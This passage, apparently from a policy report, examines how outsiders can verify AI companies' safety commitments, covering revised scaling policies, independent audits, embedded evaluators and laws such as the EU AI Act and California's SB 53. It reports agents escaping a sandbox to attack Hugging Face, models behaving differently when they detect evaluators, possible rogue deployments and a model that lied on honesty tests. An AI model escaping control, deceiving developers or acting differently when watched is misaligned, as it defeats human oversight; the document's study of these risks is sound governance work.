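An assessor also has to follow later changes, since Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes strengthened it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its formal commitments don't cover. This is reassuring, but Anthropic can't break it, because it promises only to consider a pause. Other changes weakened the policy. Anthropic had promised to show fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but by July it promised only that at least 200 employees would see them.

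Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automating research more than once. Under the July wording, a large speedup from AI tools does not by itself meet the threshold if other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The explanation is plausible, but a company that keeps redefining a threshold as its models approach it needs someone else to check the definition.

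### The critics and the reply

According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers for its AI Safety Index called the industry's retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change to its own pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety promises as worthless.

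In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that frontier models cost so much to train that every company depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to pursue safety would face pressure to behave like any other.

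Their prediction fits the pause commitment well, but not everything Anthropic did. The company kept costly protections against misuse, and Karnofsky thinks it would never have made its models so resistant to misuse without the old policy. That goal was difficult but achievable, and people across the company had to cooperate to reach it.

Karnofsky replies to the critics that a firm rule is only as good as the forecast behind it. Staff may work to meet the letter of a bad rule instead of doing something more useful. He suspects this happened with security, where the emphasis on protecting model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect many smaller, less glamorous improvements. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a change is bad or harmless. That is sensible, but he is defending his own work, and outsiders can judge the merits only if the company shows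 them the evidence.

A company can also weaken a rule without changing its text. According to Gallagher, xAI said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding tool. An assessor who looked only for revisions would have found nothing wrong at xAI, whereas Anthropic at least announced that it was weakening its commitment.

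The law does not necessarily preserve the old promise. To comply with California's SB 53, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. The assessor should therefore find out which document the law enforces.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about competitors, which lets it lower its safeguards under certain conditions. One condition is that OpenAI must first confirm that a rival's release has changed the risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

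OpenAI's conditions are stricter in some ways than those in Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI can act only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was close to a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its protections above the rival's, a minimum that Anthropic had not set. But this minimum constrains OpenAI little if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen.

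Google DeepMind's version was broader. In its 2025 framework, the company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other developers did. Meta's promise depended on rivals less directly. In 2025 it said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. Once a competitor has released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe.

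By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that all four companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing their competitors. Companies that have endorsed a joint slowdown have also made it conditional on others stopping.

### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how such conditions can work. Two companies each decide whether to keep a strict safeguard or drop it. The invented numbers below represent how well a company does overall, counting its sales, its reputation and its share of any disaster.

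| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps it** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company drops it** | 3 | 2 |

If each company has promised to keep the safeguard as long as the other does, their promises can hold a high standard in place or leave both stuck at a low one. While both keep the safeguard, neither gains by dropping it, because it would get 3 instead of 4. Once both have dropped it, neither gains by restoring it alone, because it would get 0 instead of 2, even though both would do better if they restored it together.

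Doubt alone can lead companies to abandon a safety standard, even if neither has cheated. If a company is 70% sure its rival is keeping the safeguard, its expected payoff is 2.8 from keeping its own and 2.7 from dropping it. At 60%, the payoffs are 2.4 and 2.6. When each company's confidence falls below two-thirds, both drop a safeguard they wanted to keep.

The starting point also matters. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company began with strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival fell short. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adopts the stricter ones if it has a clear lead or can see that its rivals have adopted them. If two evenly matched companies both used the new approach, each could wait indefinitely for the other. However, Anthropic also added a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost,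 though it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Better information does not always help. If overtaking a cautious rival is so profitable that the reward for dropping the safeguard alone rises from 3 to 5, each company does better by dropping it whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone cannot solve it. A penalty of more than 2 points for dropping the safeguard would, because each company would then do better by keeping it whatever the other did.

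Karnofsky doubts that even this game describes the industry. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If they wouldn't want a joint pause either, no promise by Anthropic could bring one about. But that would strengthen the case for outside enforcement over voluntary promises.

### Signs that standards are holding or falling

To tell which outcome is under way, outsiders would need to see which safeguards each company actually uses on models of similar ability, and when those safeguards changed. Published frameworks do not show this, and even the companies may not know. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply.

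A company that lowers a safeguard because of a rival should name the rival, its model and the protection that model lacks, so that others can check the claim. Such cases will be rare if standards are holding, and the company will restore the safeguard once the rival improves its own protections. If standards are falling, companies will cite competition in general, or each other's earlier revisions, and none will be the first to raise standards again.

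Anthropic's change looks more like the second pattern, because the company acted on what it expected others to do. It conceded that a situation in which a rival has overtaken a paused company "has not yet arisen". Safeguards in use have held up better than the written promises. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, and says that some other companies have adopted similar filters to block help with biological weapons.

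## Testing and auditing from outside the company

Outsiders had to trust the refusal rate OpenAI reported for Astra. They could not tell whether OpenAI had run the test well, left out a worse result, or tested the same version it later released. An outsider can settle such questions only by seeing evidence that the company does not publish.

### Three ways to get evidence

The quickest way for outsiders to check a model is to test it before its release. Outside evaluators give it dangerous tasks and see how much it can do. A working cyberattack shows that the model can produce one, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because testers with more time or skill might have succeeded. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that evaluators rarely got more than a few weeks, and often only days. Government institutes have still used such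 tests to find problems that companies then fixed before release.

Testing a model just before release is too late to catch some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on research models that OpenAI never meant to release, so testing a finished product could not have caught them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues on these grounds for letting outside testers into companies much earlier. The argument holds even though Apollo, which tests models for deception, would do some of that work itself.

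Outsiders can also review the company's own evaluations. METR did this for the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research, using a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated research more than once, so a second opinion on whether its models had reached it is useful. But reviewers who start from a company's own work may overlook a danger that the company never tested for.

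An audit of the whole organisation covers staff, records and computers as well as models. It can establish whether a safety committee approved a release before or after executives had decided on it, and whether unreleased models run under the same controls as public ones. An auditor who read the alert logs and interviewed OpenAI's on-call staff could have found out that they let an evaluation continue after the June alert, which no test of a model would have revealed.

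### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for such audits, in which auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper has many authors, including some from METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so some of the people who might do the audits helped make the case for them.

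The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- People might deliberately misuse a model, for example for fraud or cyberattacks.
- The model might do something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as permanently deleting important files.
- Someone might steal or tamper with the model or its data.
- People might come to harm through their relationship with an AI system, for example by becoming emotionally dependent on it.

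That is broader than most companies' frameworks, though it leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Auditors would look at the company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because records of how a company uses its chips can reveal an undisclosed large training run.

The paper calls for auditing the whole company because auditors can be right about everything they examined and still give readers the wrong impression. A company might show them its well-controlled flagship product while an internal tool runs with far fewer restrictions. It might loosen a filter the week after they leave. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat window may help with the same task when other software splits it into small steps. And a company can guard its product carefully but store the model weights insecurely, so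 a thief could run the model without those safeguards.

How much auditors can find out depends on their access. With "black-box" access, they can only put questions to a model and read its answers. With "grey-box" access, they can also see part of how it works, such as the reasoning it writes before answering. "White-box" access includes the model's weights. Auditors also need information that the model can't provide, such as training data, incident reports, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. They may also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, to find out how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

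Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, but other industries have dealt with similar worries. When one company considers buying another, for example, it often sends a "clean team" that can read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on the AI company's premises or on devices that it monitors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

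Deciding what to audit against is a harder problem. The paper acknowledges that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and set few standards for what it should contain. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company follows its own framework without showing that the framework is any good. Even the best framework in SaferAI's study had large gaps, and a company could pass a compliance audit without fixing any of them.

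### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. In principle, a high-level audit could therefore find with great confidence that a company is unsafe. The table shows what a favourable report would mean at each level.

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader may conclude | What the auditors could miss | Rough cost |
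|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, read some internal documents and interview key staff. | The auditors found no glaring problem in that system. | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, other systems, and any deliberate concealment. | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff across the company. | The company ran its tests as described and followed its procedures in the areas examined. | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud. | $1 million or more |
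| AAL-3, high | Stay for years, with full access to models and people and constant monitoring. | The conclusion is very likely true, and most corner-cutting would have come to light. | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself. | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident hardware records. | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat. | Entirely new ways of evading checks. | Several million dollars a year |

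Suppose a company says it has trained no large model without the security its framework requires. At AAL-1, the auditors would mostly have a signed statement saying so. At AAL-2, they could compare the statement with a sample of training logs and with records of how the company allocated its computing power. At AAL-3, they would have a full account of the computing power, so a large secret run would leave a gap. At AAL-4, the evidence would come partly from the hardware, so staff could not hide a run by falsifying the logs.

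The lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they largely depend on the company being honest. A legislator who suspects a company is careless could learn a lot from an AAL-2 audit, but one who suspects it is lying would need at least AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. In the meantime, they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

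Readers should also check what a company leaves out when it summarises its audit. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors who evaluated a system for three weeks through an ordinary interface found no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A press release might turn this into "independent experts confirmed that the model is safe". That version omits the time limit, the restricted access and the fact that the auditors looked only at cyberattacks. It also presents their failure to find evidence of a danger as confirmation that the model is safe.

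The paper describes its cost estimates as having "very high uncertainty". The costs would probably matter little to a company that trains frontier models, but some start-ups might struggle to pay even for AAL-1.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Good methods will not help much if the auditor is afraid of losing the client. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested a different arrangement.

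Researchers left some plants under the existing system and moved others, chosen at random, to a new one. Plants in the new system no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and auditors were later paid more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the old system systematically reported plant emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants then reduced their pollution.

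The Gujarat study provides much stronger evidence than the Responsible Care study, which compared companies that chose to join a scheme with companies that did not. The plants in Gujarat were chosen at random, so the difference between the two groups can be attributed to the new system.

The problem that the experiment identified probably exists in AI too. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client, whether the client makes dyes or language models. The remedy is harder to transfer, for several reasons:

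- An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a number to compare with the first one. Nobody has an instrument that measures the risk from a frontier model, although a second team could repeat some of the first team's tests.
- The plants had to meet a legal limit, and a regulator stood behind it. An AI company that gets a bad report may not have broken any rule, so a truthful audit might change its behaviour less.
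- Assigning auditors at random works only if there are plenty of qualified ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI.
- The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so the overall result does not show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get a smaller effect, or none.

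The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust audits by firms that the company picks and pays, but it does not show how much safer AI would become if that changed.

### What changed after Enron

Financial auditing faced a crisis in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after concealing its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed American companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can bar them from the field.

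The companies still pay their auditors, however, and Brundage and colleagues note that conflicts of interest have persisted. They also criticise auditors for habitually following procedures while missing larger problems, and for an "expectations gap" in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. The same gap could easily open in AI, where "audit" already covers anything from a few weeks of testing to years of supervision.

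The paper recommends a similar board to audit the AI auditors, with many members from outside both industries. It also calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company, such as a levy on the whole industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want an accurate report. They have less reason to care about losses that their policies exclude, which might well include a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one option over the others because there is little evidence on how well any of them would work.

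### Who does this work in 2026

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access to frontier models as any customer. METR got much more in February and March 2026, when it studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's unedited reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly resistant to being found and shut down. An outsider would have struggled to reach either conclusion from system cards.

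In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its own risk staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do this too. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December as part of the White House accord.

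Anthropic announced in October that METR had begun to get this kind of access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's team had six members. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November.

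| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research | Employee-like access. METR publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can redact non-public information. |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run. |
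| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with access limited to what the assessment needs. Apollo will publish two reports. |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings. |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right on the published terms, because OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it thinks a particular assessment needs, whereas an employee can often follow a problem from one team to another.

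### How independent they are

More than 100 researchers and practitioners have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say an evaluator should not belong to a frontier company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on what it finds. They also want each company to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

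According to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier companies. METR acknowledges on its website that companies give it free model access and tokens, the units in which they charge for use. That is a much weaker tie than a fee, but METR could not do this work if companies stopped cooperating.

The arrangements with Goodfire and Accenture raise more questions about independence. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which counts in favour of its independence. Judging Accenture by the forum's conditions would require knowing how much other business it does with Anthropic.

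Personal ties are hard to avoid because the field is small. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Companies reply, correctly, that former staff are well placed to evaluate a model. A rule that excluded all of them might also leave too few auditors. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do specific technical tasks but not lead an audit.

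Embedding could also create new loyalties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko also quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the on-site evaluators might reduce the problem, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that made embedding attractive.

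### Who sets the scope

A company can greatly influence an audit by deciding what it covers. At OpenAI, METR can look for any kind of misaligned behaviour, but only within one training run. If a different run had worse problems, METR's report could be accurate and still falsely reassure people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when they find something worrying.

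Apollo Research plans to test specific claims, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach more generally. Specific claims are more useful to outside readers than statements like "we take alignment seriously", which are too vague to disprove. But a company that chose the claims could leave out the ones it expected to fail, so an assessor should look for important claims that nobody has tested.

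### Who may publish, and what

A company can limit what the public learns from an outside study without suppressing the report. In METR's study of four companies, none had the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing, and each could remove non-public information about itself.

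METR acknowledged, with unusual frankness, that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims it could not firmly support is reasonable. Still, the admission suggests that an evaluator can face some of the pressure found in Gujarat without being paid by the company.

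METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can leave readers with a conclusion but few of the reasons for it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

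OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has a different restriction, which prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because readers would learn something from a refusal to confirm a statement. OpenAI can also ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

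Edwards expects redaction to become a political and commercial question. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disputes over redactions to an arbitrator so that the company does not settle them alone. They would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, so that somebody outside management could compare it with the redacted version.

### After a bad finding

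Under these voluntary arrangements, an evaluator can publish a bad finding but depends on others to act on it. Apollo warns in its principles that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Axios that what the companies are doing is good but depends only on their goodwill.

Companies sometimes fix problems that outside reviewers find, even when they don't have to. In 2026, outside reviewers with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in it, and the company then expanded the monitoring. Nobody could have compelled OpenAI to do so, and another company could ignore the same findings.

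An evaluator that publishes a damaging report also risks losing access to the next model. Some may soften their criticism to avoid that, even if the company never threatens them. A better contract would specify, before the work begins, who has to respond to a serious finding and by what date, whether the activity stops in the meantime, and who decides when the problem is resolved. It would also guarantee the evaluator's access for a fixed period, regardless of what the evaluator reports.

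### Models that change faster than the methods

A common objection is that auditors cannot keep up. Financial auditors examine a year that has already ended, but AI companies can change a model's tools, filters or instructions at any time, so a conclusion about a system's behaviour may be out of date within days. Krywko also points out that there is no agreed standard yet for a rigorous AI audit, so even recent reports may be hard to compare.

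Models may also behave differently when an auditor is present. In August 2026, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

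Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is not convinced that random samples of ordinary use are enough, because they will not help anyone anticipate a problem that has not happened yet. Sampling and testing seem to complement each other, since samples can show whether a model behaves as well in real use as it did in tests, and tests can put it in dangerous situations that ordinary users have not yet created.

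A shortage of people makes it harder for outside evaluators to keep up. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and that any role without a match goes unaudited. Few evaluators could staff such a team at present. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics who already have many of the technical skills, and letting large professional firms work with small specialist ones.

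The objection that audit findings go out of date is strongest against tests of what a model can do, because a company's decision-making changes more slowly. If an auditor finds that nobody on the night shift can stop a dangerous test, that will probably still be true next month, even if the company has a new model by then. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as training runs and releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

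They also want each conclusion to lapse when the conditions behind it change. For example, an audit might remain valid only while the company uses the same model, safeguards and release method. Until reports routinely state such conditions, readers can at least compare the audit's date and model version with those of the current product.

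## What governments can verify, and with what powers

A government can sometimes get evidence that a company would rather keep private, whereas outside evaluators work on terms the company has accepted. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued the company in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, compared with the 27 it had disclosed publicly.

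The two counts may differ because they use different definitions or cover different periods. But if the allegation is right, an assessor who read everything OpenAI published would have known about roughly a third of the incidents.

The table compares the main powers as they stood in December 2026.

| Power | Status | Claims it can check | Evidence officials can compel | What can follow a false claim |
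|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Whether a model's documentation, tests and safeguards meet the Act | Documents, and access to the model | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or an order to withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Whether a company follows its own framework and describes its risks honestly | Regular reports, with more only through an investigation | Up to $1 million per violation |
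| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Similar reports, and possibly more under future rules | Civil penalties |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, audits in January 2028 | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit | An audit report, which the company may redact | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| UK and US test institutes | Operating by agreement | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | None | Possibly an unfavourable report |
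| Consumer protection and nuisance law | Several cases pending | What a company told the public, and whether its conduct endangered people | Records and testimony | Court orders, penalties and loss of profits |
| Securities law | In force | What a company told investors | Records and testimony | Penalties and damages |

### Europe can demand the model itself

The European Union has the widest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation on it. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

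These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Gao Ya's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), it can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to do so, order corrective measures, and impose fines.

If a company told the office that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, officials could ask for the test and its full results. If those did not settle the matter, they could get access to the model and run their own tests. The Act also lets the Commission fine a company for refusing access or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company could be fined for lying even if its model were safe. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers extend to evaluating models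 before release.

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies that haven't signed to meet the Code's three chapters in some other way. The safety and security chapter requires a framework much like the ones companies already write. Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so following the Code doesn't mean that European officials have approved a particular chance of disaster.

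The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the grace period has ended. The requests are only a first step, though, because the companies write the answers themselves.

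Staffing would limit any attempt to go further. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. METR alone reportedly put six people into Anthropic, so the whole unit could form six teams of that size, with nobody left for other work.

The office also has to find out when something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The attack came weeks before the office could enforce anything, and it partly involved research models that OpenAI never meant to sell, which a law about products on the European market may not clearly cover. The office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers.

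A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has postponed some other parts of the Act. As Gao explains, companies have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which involve systems used in sensitive settings. The delay doesn't apply to the duties on frontier models, which officials can already enforce.

### California enforces what the company wrote

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models used only inside the company. The developer must publish the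 framework and comply with it, but the statute doesn't set a minimum standard for most of these subjects.

It also places few limits on weakening a framework. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If it deleted a commitment to pause, it would have to explain why in public, but nobody would have to accept the explanation.

The ban on false statements may prove more useful. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. A company can easily keep a promise to "consider" outside testing, but if it falsely announces that the testing took place, the vagueness of the promise won't protect it. It could still escape liability by showing that the statement was made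 in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

Officials receive some information automatically. When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

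SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test models, enter a laboratory or demand the data behind a summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that compliance will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but its description of the statute is fair.

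*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful about SB 53, presenting it as a way to use companies' expertise while producing evidence that government can check. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The two reports therefore differ more on the law's prospects than on its present condition. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

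A legislator should also look at what the bill lost before it was enacted. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of internal models confidential.

The lower cap matters most for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but 0.005% for one with $20 billion, which could face a fine of up to $600 million under the European rules. The Californian cap applies to each violation, so a long series of breaches could cost more, and a public finding might hurt a company more than the fine. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex could complain but couldn't sue for the fine.

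### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 requires developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't qualify, and Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state took the same view.

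The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gets at or tampers with a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
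- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

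The developer makes that judgment first, often before anyone in government knows about the incident, and it has an obvious reason to decide that the incident does not qualify. By July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that it had been a mistake to sign the narrower law and veto his earlier bill. OpenAI also wants the law to go further by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate models, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

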